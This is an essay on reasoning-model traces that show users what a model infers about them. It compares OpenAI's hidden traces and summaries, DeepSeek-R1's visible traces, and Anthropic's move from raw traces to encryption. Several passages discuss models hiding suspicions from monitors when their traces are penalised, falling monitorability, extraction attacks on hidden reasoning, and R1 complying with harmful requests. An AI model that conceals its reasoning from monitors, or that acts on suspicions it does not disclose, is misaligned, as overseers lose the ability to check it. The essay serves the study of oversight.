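# AI reasoning traces that show users what a model infers about them

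## What reasoning traces are and how users come to appear in them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working text, called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. In the trace, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. It often also writes about the user, and may guess that they are a student, are upset or are testing the system. Such a guess is an inference about the user, meaning a statement about their feelings, motives, identity, competence or vulnerability that they did not make themselves. Some products show these inferences on the screen.

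### From question to trace to answer

A language model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each new token depends on the text before it. When the model begins its answer, that text includes the trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the trace to working memory. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed series of layers and can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through text the model has already written. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the trace. Easier tasks don't require this, but a model may still tend to reason in writing.

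The tendency comes from training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reproduces the template that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its R1 model. The template describes a conversation between a User and an Assistant, in which the Assistant first thinks through the problem "in the mind" and then provides the answer, with each part in its own pair of tags. DeepSeek rewarded outputs for reaching the right result in the right format, regardless of what the reasoning contained. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward that discouraged mixing languages, and trained the model on sample traces that it had filtered and in some cases corrected by hand. Some of what sounds human in R1's traces may therefore come from the people who chose the samples.

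Marjanović and colleagues annotated 400 of R1's traces and found that they follow a regular order. The model defines the problem, reaches an interim answer, reconsiders it one or more times (these passages tend to open with "Wait" or "Alternatively") and then settles on a final answer. In one trace, about a school problem on bolts of fibre for a robe, R1 wrote "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" and reconsidered the meaning of "half that much" three times. Its final answer is a three-step calculation with no sign of hesitation.

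*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts reasoning steps by the kind of thinking they involve. It finds that evaluation makes up 18.8% of the steps in traces but only 5.4% of those in final answers, where recall and application account for nearly three quarters. Most evaluation therefore stays in the trace, and guesses about the user are often part of that evaluation.

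Software handles a reasoning trace as ordinary text with a marker in front. According to OpenAI's (2025) format guide for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights, the model emits one marker to open an "analysis" channel for its reasoning and another to open a "final" channel for its reply. A parser then routes the reasoning into a separate stream, as the programmer Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning*. Ronacher stresses that this separation is a learned convention and can fail. Some older models, with thinking switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool instead. DeepSeek's developer documentation page *Thinking Mode* describes a similar split, with the reasoning and the answer in separate fields of the response. Whether users see the reasoning field depends on how the product is designed.

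### Three forms of display and three readers

Companies show users the raw trace, a thought summary, or nothing. The raw trace is the reasoning text exactly as the model wrote it, and DeepSeek returns this text to any programmer who calls its service. A thought summary is a shorter text that a second model, the summariser, writes from the raw trace.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can instead see a summary written by a different model, though newer Claude models leave that field empty by default. Customers still pay for all the hidden text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under which programmers can request a summary but never the raw text. OpenAI has withheld raw traces since its first reasoning model, o1. The programmer Willison expresses frustration with this in *Notes on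 OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Google also supplies thought summaries for its Gemini models on request.

Users and developers read traces for different reasons. A user waiting for a reply may glance at the trace to see what is taking so long or to judge whether to trust the result. A developer, who builds a product on the model or trains the model itself, reads it to find out why an answer went wrong. Google advises developers to study the thought summaries when a reply is not what they expected. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) lets developers and safety researchers see the raw trace but states that users should see a summary instead, written by a summariser that also blocks harmful content. According to the guidance, raw text may contain harmful material or disclose instructions that the developer meant to keep private.

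The remaining reader is the monitor, a person or program that reads traces to detect misbehaviour by the model. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated monitor that flags suspicious interactions, so that the company can block the response, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. They argue that traces are worth reading because training rewards the final answer for looking helpful and harmless but mostly leaves the trace alone. A trace may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

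This argument weakens if training puts pressure on the trace, meaning that reward or penalty depends, directly or indirectly, on what the trace contains. Indirect pressure is easy to create by accident. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its traces, they may give a lower rating to an answer because they dislike its trace, and the next round of training then teaches the model that preference.

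A monitor also needs to know how far to believe what it reads. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace states what actually drove the answer. Under the demanding test that Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) set in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a reasoning step is faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe several ways traces can fall short. A model may reach its answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing a trace, while the words reflect little of that computation. Or it may carry its real reasoning in word choices that no ordinary reader would notice. A readable trace can have any of these faults,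 so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats legibility, whether a human can follow the text, separately from faithfulness.

Monitorability, how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the trace, is another separate property. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of security flaws in code. Even with the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, the jury matched the human grade only 42% of the time. Marking every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

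The newest models are also harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remain legible. They want companies to give raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several companies have already shared their raw traces with the evaluator METR under agreed terms.

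### Why traces mention the user

The user appears even in traces for trivial requests. OpenAI's sample trace for "What is 2 + 2?" begins "User asks", and DeepSeek's sample for a weather query opens with "The user is asking about the weather in Hangzhou tomorrow" and ends with a note to share the forecast "with the user". The third person may come partly from training templates like R1-Zero's, which present the exchange as a conversation between a User and an Assistant. With this wording, a user who opens a trace reads text that is about them but not addressed to them.

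Most requests leave something out, and the model has to fill the gap before it can start. Usually the meaning of a phrase is unclear, as with "half that much" in the robe problem, but when a request is odd, the gap is the user's reason for making it. In a screenshot in The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, DeepSeek-R1 is adding two and two. The sum is not in doubt, so the model considers why anyone would ask: "Maybe it's a trick question?" Marjanović and colleagues saw something similar when they gave R1 incorrect or distracting information. It noted the contradiction and spent effort deliberating over the user's intentions, then typically went along with what the user had supplied.

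Models have more reason to make inferences about the user when judging whether a request is harmful, because the same words can come from a worried parent or from someone planning an assault. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, breaks traces into segments and labels the purpose of each. A typical safe trace begins with an inference about intent, such as "The user might be trying to bypass content moderation", then flags the ethical or legal problem and steers towards prevention. An unsafe trace may also begin with an inference about intent but then provide the harmful method anyway. *SafeRBench* examines harmful requests, where suspicion is often fair, so it doesn't measure how often models infer the same intent from innocent users.

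The model must also choose a tone. OpenAI's documentation gives a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" In it, the model considers adding a hint of the city's charm, then settles on a direct answer that gives the user "what they're looking for". The wording is the summariser's, but the deliberation is about how to pitch a short answer to a stranger. When the subject is an illness or a divorce, choosing a tone involves guessing how the user feels.

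### A resignation letter at 3 a.m.

The following example is invented. A user asks a chatbot how to word a resignation letter, and the app passes the user's local time, 3 a.m., to the model along with the message. The model writes this trace:

> They give no job title or notice period, so they probably want a short, neutral template. It's 3 a.m. for them, so they may be upset or unable to sleep. They might be resigning to punish their manager rather than because they want to leave. If they're acting on impulse and send the letter tonight, they could lose their income, so I should suggest rereading it in the morning.

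The final answer is a four-line letter with a blank for the last working day, followed by a suggestion to reread it in the morning before sending it.

In the opening sentence, the model guesses what sort of letter the user wants. It needs some idea of this to write the letter, and the guess determines the letter's length and formality. A monitor learns little from the guess beyond whether the model understood the request. Few users would object to it, and some would find it useful because they can see which details to add if they want a more specific letter.

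The guess about the user's mood probably makes the reply gentler. It also shows a monitor that the model infers emotional states from the time of day. That is harmless here, but it would matter a great deal if the model then proposed using the user's distress to keep them talking or sell them something. Users could take the guess as kindness or as surveillance. A night-shift nurse would find it wrong, because 3 a.m. is the middle of their working day.

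The suspicion about the manager seems to have little effect on the letter, except perhaps that the model takes more care to leave out grievances. Yet a monitor might value this sentence more than any other in the trace. If similar sentences appeared across thousands of conversations, they would show that the model is quick to assume bad motives, which nobody could tell from its polite answers. To the user, the sentence is an accusation without evidence, displayed directly above a courteous letter.

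The judgement of risk leads to the only piece of advice in the reply. Its presence in the trace lets a monitor check that the model had a reason for its caution. In a worse case, it would show that the model had recognised a danger and carried on regardless. A user who really was about to quit in a temper may be grateful for the judgement, but one who has planned the move for six months and has another job waiting may well feel patronised.

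What the user sees depends on how the app displays the trace. If the app hides the trace, the user gets only a letter and some mild advice. If it shows the raw trace, the user can read every sentence. If it shows a summary, the summariser might drop the suspicion about the manager, which spares the user but also hides it from any monitor that sees only the summary. The summariser might also write "The user is upset and resigning on impulse", which states two guesses as facts. Li and colleagues warn, though they did not test for this, that a summary can strip out hedging and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

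Users are most likely to resent the sentences about their mood, motives and risk, but a monitor needs to see those sentences exactly as the model wrote them. Korbak and colleagues fear that showing traces to users would bring heavy pressure to train models to write traces that "look safe". After such training, a monitor may no longer be able to tell from a trace how the model reached its answer.

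## OpenAI's o1, which hid its raw reasoning and showed a summary

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), includes several of the model's raw traces as demonstrations and briefly explains why users of the product would see only a summary.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning partly because it wanted to keep the trace useful for monitoring. If a trace is legible and faithful, a monitor can use it to "read the mind" of the model, and OpenAI hoped one day to check traces for signs that a model was manipulating the user. This works only if the model writes its reasoning in unaltered form, so OpenAI concluded that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace. Without that training, the trace may contain things that OpenAI would never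 allow in an answer, and OpenAI did not want users to see an "unaligned" trace. OpenAI said it had also weighed user experience and "competitive advantage" but did not say how much each factor counted.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's raw reasoning had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its final answer, and it showed users a summary of the reasoning.

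OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and this improved its reasoning. The trace was untrained only in the sense that OpenAI ruled out training it to obey policy or please a reader. Even that is hard to reconcile with the safety section of the same post, where OpenAI reports success from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". On a set of hard prompts that included jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), o1-preview replied safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a trace.

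OpenAI did not explain how the two statements fit together. Perhaps it taught o1 the policies and how to reason about them, but did not penalise a trace for considering an answer that broke them. In that case the policies still shaped the trace, and probably led to more guesses about users in it, because a model that has learned to check requests against a policy on harmful intent will tend to write about the user's intent.

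### Untrained, shown and inoffensive

OpenAI's reasoning implies that it is hard for a trace to be untrained (in the narrow sense), shown to users and reliably inoffensive all at once. In the resignation example, a user shown an untrained trace might be offended to read, "They might be resigning to punish their manager rather than because they want to leave."

If the company gives up on inoffensiveness and shows the raw trace, a user who is leaving to look after a sick parent reads an accusation of spite. The user can at least correct it, and the monitor can work from the same text. But the company has then shown users something that its own rules would keep out of a reply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. A section of the rulebook called "Assume best intentions" gives the example of a user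 who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, where a reply that opens with ethical questions breaks the rule. If OpenAI trains only the model's answers to follow this rule, its trace can still be judgmental.

o1 gave up on showing the trace. The monitor can read the suspicion word for word, while the user gets a courteous letter and perhaps a summary. If the suspicion made the letter colder than it should have been, the user can't tell why, or even that anything happened.

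The company could instead train the model with a penalty for sentences in the trace that cast suspicion on the user. The sentence about the manager would soon disappear. But the penalty depends only on the words, so a model can avoid it either by no longer suspecting the user or by leaving the suspicion out of the trace. A monitor reading the trace could not tell which had happened. Experiments that penalised traces have produced this kind of concealment.

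It may still be possible to have all three. If training on final answers happened to make a model charitable throughout, it could write kind traces without any training pressure on the traces themselves, though no company could promise that it always would. A company could also tell the model to reason politely, but at present this works badly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found that leading models have little control over their own traces. OpenAI finds this reassuring, since a model that can't restyle its reasoning on request should also struggle to hide things from a monitor. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. If models gain enough of it, a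 company could get polite traces by asking for them, but would have less reason to trust what they say.

### Whether a summary solves the problem

The user reads a summary while the monitor still reads the raw trace. The company can train the summariser to be as tactful as it likes, because no monitor has to rely on the summary. This works well for most material. For example, a summary of the model's reasoning about a geometry problem can leave out the false starts, and the user loses little.

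A summary works much less well when the guess itself is offensive, as with the suspicion about the manager. If the summariser reports the suspicion, the user still reads the accusation. (Developers complained that Google's summaries for Gemini were rude.) Leaving it out gives the user no chance to correct it. A vague version, such as "Considering the user's reasons for leaving", tells the user that the model has thought about their motives but not what it concluded, which some people would find worse than the accusation.

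Summaries can also let user preferences back into the trace. A user who dislikes a summary may give the reply a thumbs-down, and training the reasoning model on such ratings puts indirect pressure on the trace. To avoid this, the company has to keep the ratings and the trace separate in training. Such barriers do fail. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which OpenAI's automatic graders accidentally had access to the traces.

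All this matters less if untrained reasoning rarely offends anyone. OpenAI did not say how often this happened with o1, and there seems to be no public count for any model. Offence may not even have been the main worry. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives "reasoning about potential answers that might violate Model Spec policies" as its example of unaligned content. A trace in which the model works out how to make a poison before refusing to explain it would fit that description. A guess that someone is resigning out of spite breaks no obvious policy, so it fits better under "user experience", which OpenAI mentioned in 2024 but did not discuss.

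The closest published evidence covers o1's answers rather than its reasoning. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, OpenAI found that o1-preview complied 97.6% of the time and GPT-4o 92.4%. Writing out its reasoning evidently did not make o1 more likely to refuse harmless requests. The figures don't cover what it wrote about users before it helped them. In the remaining 2.4% of cases, the model had probably misread the request or the intent behind it, and a real user would have been refused without seeing the raw reasoning.

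A company that wants to reliably avoid offending users has reason to hide its traces even if nearly all of them are harmless. If one trace in 10,000 contained an insult, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would display 10,000 insults a day, and users could post any of them online. DeepSeek accepted this risk when it released R1 with visible traces four months after o1-preview.

### The commercial motive

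One objection is that the secrecy is mainly commercial. OpenAI has never denied a commercial motive, and its 2025 Model Spec again cites "competitive reasons" as well as unaligned content. The commercial concern is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Traces let the student imitate the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for this reason.

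OpenAI has since tested whether exact reasoning traces are more useful than summaries for copying a model. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. This is good evidence that summaries protect the company. It also suggests that they leave out a good deal of substance, some of which a user might have wanted.

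OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, comes closest to a reply and presents distillation as a safety problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that someone who copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* adds that extracting a trace can reveal information withheld from the final answer. OpenAI has worked hard to prevent extraction. According to O'Shei, attacks designed to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a caller edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that followed it.

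The safety reply has some force, but it doesn't establish which motive matters more, because a copy without safeguards is also a cheap competitor. Monitoring is a reason to leave the trace untrained, but a monitor can read the trace whether or not users can. It supports hiding the trace only indirectly, because users who saw unflattering text might press the company to train it away, as Korbak and colleagues fear. Fear of copying is a reason to hide every trace, including the polite ones. The commercial motive is therefore enough to explain the policy by itself, though the safety reasons may be sincere.

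### Catching a misreading

Users also lose a way to find out that the model has misunderstood them. When o1 launched, Willison complained that OpenAI billed developers for reasoning they could not see. O'Shei makes the same complaint about the newer models and adds that the trace is often the first sign that an agent on a long, lightly supervised task has gone wrong. A person who sees it in time can stop the agent before it does something destructive.

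In an ordinary chat, the stakes are lower but the misreading may be harder to spot. Suppose a user asks for a resignation letter, and the model infers that they are resigning out of spite and leaves out the usual thanks and offer to help with the handover. The letter looks complete, so a user who hasn't seen the inference may send it, curt as it is. If they had seen it, they could have written "I'm leaving to look after my father" and received a warmer letter.

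OpenAI's remedies partly address this. Repeating useful ideas from the trace in the answer helps when the idea is a step in a proof, but a model is unlikely to repeat an accusation in a courteous reply. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in ChatGPT in March 2026, can show a plan before it answers so that the user can redirect it partway through. A plan for "a brief, formal letter" might prompt the user to ask for something friendlier, but it would not necessarily include the model's reason for choosing a brief one.

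Another remedy is for the model to ask the user. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. For the resignation letter, this would be better than a visible trace, because a question such as "Would you like to thank your manager?" lets the user correct the guess without insulting anyone. Asking helps only when the model treats its guess as uncertain.

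OpenAI also accepts the general principle behind the objection. In March 2026 it wrote that fairness depends on users knowing the reasons for an AI's conduct towards them, and it offers the Model Spec as a means to that end. But the Model Spec is a public rulebook for how the model should treat people in general, so a user can't learn from it that the model took them for spiteful.

### The policy in December 2026

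OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API, according to a later note on the launch post, but the display policy has outlasted the model. The Model Spec of October 2025 defines a "hidden chain-of-thought message" that users and developers may see, at most, in summarised form. OpenAI has updated the Spec at least three times since. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the newest version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on memory, personalisation and oversight, among other things, but does not mention hidden reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 rule therefore probably still applies, and OpenAI's developer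 documentation is consistent with it. ChatGPT's 2026 model release notes announce the upfront plan but no display of raw traces.

In new guidance quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has made. By this standard, the model could suggest that someone reread a resignation letter in the morning, but should not quietly write a weaker one. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should, where possible, work what it knows about a user into its replies silently or naturally. A user who sees only the reply will find it hard to tell whether the model is being tactful or has privately decided what they want.

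OpenAI's staff have kept defending traces as a safety tool. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues warn about training pressure on traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance also made the model reveal less of its thinking. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the paper Pachocki co-wrote had asked developers to report such changes.

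Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers returned to the subject in November. They measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can control the trace it writes. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concluded from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. This weakens OpenAI's 2024 case for hiding the raw trace from users, which was partly that doing so would give a monitor an honest trace. If more of the reasoning now happens outside the trace, monitoring the trace reveals less than OpenAI hoped, and users still can't see what the model has written about them.

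## DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed their raw reasoning

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Both companies showed users the raw trace, which OpenAI had refused to do with o1. DeepSeek still does. Anthropic began replacing raw traces with summaries three months later and no longer offers raw traces under any setting.

### What R1 wrote about its users

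Marjanović and colleagues describe R1 as the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. In some of their tests, they deliberately gave R1 false information. One test asked where you cross the Arctic Circle in Norway and supplied a passage that put the crossing at Oslo. R1's trace noted that Oslo lies far to the south and that the passage might contain an error, but concluded, "I have to go with what's written there". R1 then answered only "Oslo". A user who saw only that answer might think R1 didn't know where the Arctic Circle is, but the trace shows that R1 suspected a mistake and assumed the user wanted an answer from the passage anyway.

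Another test gave R1 short texts labelled positive or negative, 16 of each, and had it label a new one without instructions. When all the labels were right, R1 scored 98% and its traces averaged about 407 tokens. When three quarters of them were wrong, it scored 30% and the traces grew to about 2,412 tokens. R1 used some of the extra text to work out what the user could have meant. In one trace, it considered whether the user had reversed the labels, then settled on the theory that a text was positive if it contained an even number of e's. R1 gave the user the benefit of the doubt by assuming the labels followed a rule rather than being mistakes, but it was wrong.

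R1 also judged whether users meant harm. Asked to encourage bullying, it identified the harmful intent, refused and talked about respect and seeking support. But it gave harmful responses to 30% of 200 harmful requests, compared with 18% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without a reasoning stage. For requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, the figures were 46.4% and 3.6%. Marjanović and colleagues do not report how often R1 wrote down a suspicion and then helped anyway.

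Their examples are mild and concern what users wanted, since the tests did not include conversations about a user's troubles. Little in R1's training would have stopped it from writing harsher things, because DeepSeek barely evaluated the thinking itself, as Mowshowitz points out in *On DeepSeek's r1*. A final round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness may have softened the traces somewhat.

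### How readers took R1's traces

Many readers liked the raw traces. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story*, a column from the week R1 caused alarm in the American AI industry, called the visible trace "a surprise hit". Most chatbots present an empty box, and users learn what to type by trial and error. R1's trace began with an inference about what the user wanted and a plan for responding. Platformer compared this to an assistant who explains their understanding of a task before starting work. On this account, inferences about the user were a large part of the appeal. But these inferences concerned the task, like the guess in the resignation example that the user wants a short, neutral template, so the praise is little evidence of how users would react to a trace that accused them of spite.

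People in China also brought their personal troubles to DeepSeek. Shine, a Shanghai news site, reported in April 2025 that users praised the app's deep-thinking mode, which displays the trace, as compassionate and non-judgmental. Its example is a screenshot in which DeepSeek comforts a blogger who felt he had wasted a lot of time by saying he had been "using limited energy to survive". The post received 11,000 likes on the social network RedNote. The quoted text is addressed to the blogger, so it probably comes from the final answer rather than the trace.

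Other accounts of users moved by DeepSeek are also mainly about its answers rather than its reasoning. BBC's *DeepSeek moved me to tears* describes Holly Wang, 28, who logged on every night for "therapy sessions" and talked about her grandmother's death. 海峡都市报 (2025), a newspaper in Fujian province, describes a user who had insisted on treatment for their dying mother and feared that this had only prolonged her suffering. DeepSeek's reply described how the mother might have seen it, and the user wrote that it made them cry. People in this position are the most likely to find guesses about their feelings in a trace, but neither account describes a reaction to one.

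On the discussion site Lemmy, the commenter sp3ctr4l, who is autistic, said R1's trace was almost exactly what goes through their own head when something important may depend on a conversation. Another commenter parodied the trace with an inner dialogue in which a short greeting causes panic. Complaints about insulting traces are hard to find in coverage from early 2025. This is weak evidence that there were none, because journalists were mostly explaining why the app was popular, and people who disliked a trace could just close it.

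OpenAI reacted within weeks by showing more of its o3-mini model's reasoning. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI said users had told it that this helped build trust. It still hid the raw trace, saying it was "hard to understand", a reason it had not given when it launched o1. R1's popularity suggests that many people could follow a raw trace well enough to enjoy it. Users complained almost immediately, and some accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek.

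### Why Anthropic showed Claude's reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an optional "extended thinking" mode, in which the same model took more time and wrote out its reasoning before replying. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons for showing this text raw: trust, alignment and interest. Users who could watch Claude reason would find its answers easier to understand and check, and might get better results. Anthropic's alignment researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its replies to spot possible deception. The traces were also often fascinating, and some of Anthropic's mathematicians and physicists found them eerily similar to how they worked through hard problems.

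Of these reasons, trust is the best one for showing traces to users, and it is close to what Platformer had liked about R1. The alignment reason is weaker, because Anthropic's researchers can compare reasoning with replies whether or not customers see the reasoning. Showing it to customers helps with alignment only if outsiders notice contradictions that the company missed.

Anthropic also warned users that the reasoning would seem "more detached and less personal-sounding" than Claude's replies, because the company had not applied its standard character training to the trace. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes this training, which starts with researchers listing traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and a wish for a warm relationship with people. Claude writes messages that would bring out a trait, then writes several responses to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the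 trait. Anthropic uses the rankings to train a preference model that scores responses, and uses that model to shape Claude's behaviour. The researchers check closely how each trait changes Claude and adjust the list.

Anthropic did not apply character training to the trace because it wanted to give Claude "maximum leeway" to think whatever it needed to in order to reach an answer. It accepted that some of these thoughts would be wrong, misleading or half-baked, and would frustrate some users. Users therefore saw a trace and a reply that differed in manner. In the resignation example, character training would discourage the model from accusing the user of spite in its reply, but not in the trace.

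When the trace is cooler than the reply, it may not be the model's real opinion with the politeness removed. Anthropic itself cautioned against trusting the trace that far. Its research suggested that models "very often" base decisions on factors they never mention in their reasoning, and it concluded that monitoring the traces of current models could not support a strong argument that they were safe. So if a user checks a trace for signs of prejudice and finds no suspicion, the model may still have treated them as suspect.

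OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted their models to think freely, but OpenAI hid the raw reasoning, while Anthropic showed it as a "research preview" and warned people what to expect. Anthropic didn't apply character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, though other training could still have influenced it. Anthropic has since admitted that it accidentally trained on the reasoning traces of some later models.

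### Hidden thoughts and withheld passages

Anthropic worried that if models learned during training that their thoughts would be shown to users, they might have an incentive to think less predictably or "to deliberately hide certain thoughts". It called this much more speculative than its other concern, that attackers could study visible traces to design better jailbreaks.

The worry applies even without the direct penalties on traces discussed under o1. A model might change what it writes if it knows it has an audience and has some reason to care how that audience reacts. Training it to please users could supply that reason. Hiding traces from users would only partly help, since a model could also learn that monitors read them. Anthropic thought the problem would be more serious in future, more capable models, and said it would reconsider showing traces in later releases.

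If Claude's reasoning contained potentially harmful content on subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic would encrypt that part and show the user a message that the remaining reasoning was unavailable. Anthropic wanted to do this rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high. Claude could still write such passages, because thinking about a dangerous subject may be necessary for a harmless answer.

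The rule did not cover unflattering guesses about the user, so these stayed on the screen. It could also make users wrongly think they were under suspicion. If a parent asks how predators approach children online and the trace breaks off with that message, the parent may well conclude that Claude has taken them for a predator, even if the safety system was reacting only to the subject. Anthropic's help page for its apps, *Using extended thinking*, explains that thinking stops when it involves information that may pose "an elevated risk of harm or misuse", and suggests rewording the request if the interruption affects the answer. The parent cannot tell from the message or this advice what Claude thought of them.

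### From summaries to encryption

Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarise longer traces with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released on 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for the two models, only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising, so users still saw the rest in full. Developers who wanted every trace unsummarised could ask Anthropic's sales team for access to a "Developer Mode".

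In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025), Anthropic said it had made the change "to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models". In its developer documentation, it wrote that summaries kept the benefits of thinking while "preventing misuse", but didn't specify what misuse. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch reported in *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* (2025) that, in a draft of its announcement, Anthropic gave protecting its "competitive advantages" as part of the reason.

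The 5% threshold suggests that Anthropic was trying to keep rivals from copying its model's reasoning, not to spare users' feelings. Long traces tend to come from hard problems, whose traces a rival would most like to copy. A trace about a resignation letter would be far too short to trigger the summariser, so the user would still have read the suspicion about the manager word for word.

Over the following year, it became difficult to tell whether Claude's users were seeing its raw thinking or a summary. Amazon resells access to Claude, and the table in AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and Claude 4 models as returning summaries, with no mention of the short traces. In *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a 2026 forum thread, regular users disagreed about whether Claude's displayed thinking was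 raw. One argued that it appeared too quickly for a second model to have written it. Others noticed that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it repeated its statement about showing most traces in full, but it dropped the statement from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, today's models don't show raw traces. Speed doesn't distinguish a summary from a raw trace, because summaries can appear almost as fast as the model thinks. It is unclear when the last raw traces disappeared.

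In April 2026, Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview. By default, the company's API (the interface other companies' software uses to access Claude) returned none of the model's thinking in readable form, as Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* explains. Most newer models work the same way. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the text is that the reply starts to appear sooner.

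The API still sends the full reasoning, but in an encrypted form that the developer cannot read. The developer's software stores this encrypted block and sends it back when the model pauses to use a tool or the user writes another message. Anthropic's server then decrypts it so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a weakness in this arrangement. A customer could get Claude to print the reasoning inside an encrypted block by editing the conversation before it. Anthropic says that people who want to copy its models do this on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. Its API therefore now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block are unchanged, and returns an error if they are not. The check covers every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it covers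 only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Developers with honest reasons for editing a conversation can drop the affected reasoning and carry on. Anthropic makes the same safety argument against copying as OpenAI does.

Anthropic never gave sparing users' feelings as a reason for any of these steps. The closest it came was in February 2025, when it acknowledged that some users might find the detached, half-baked text frustrating. It had decided to accept that drawback, and didn't mention it again when it introduced summaries or encryption. Someone at the company may still have had users' feelings in mind, but concerns about security and copying are enough to explain what Anthropic did.

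Anthropic has given one reason that does concern people's interests, which is that thinking blocks can contain private information. On several recent models, Claude can use a block only within the account that created it or a linked one. If a developer publishes a transcript by mistake, this helps keep outsiders from accessing the reasoning inside. That protects the people described in the reasoning, though it doesn't let those people read what it says about them.

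### What users can see in December 2026

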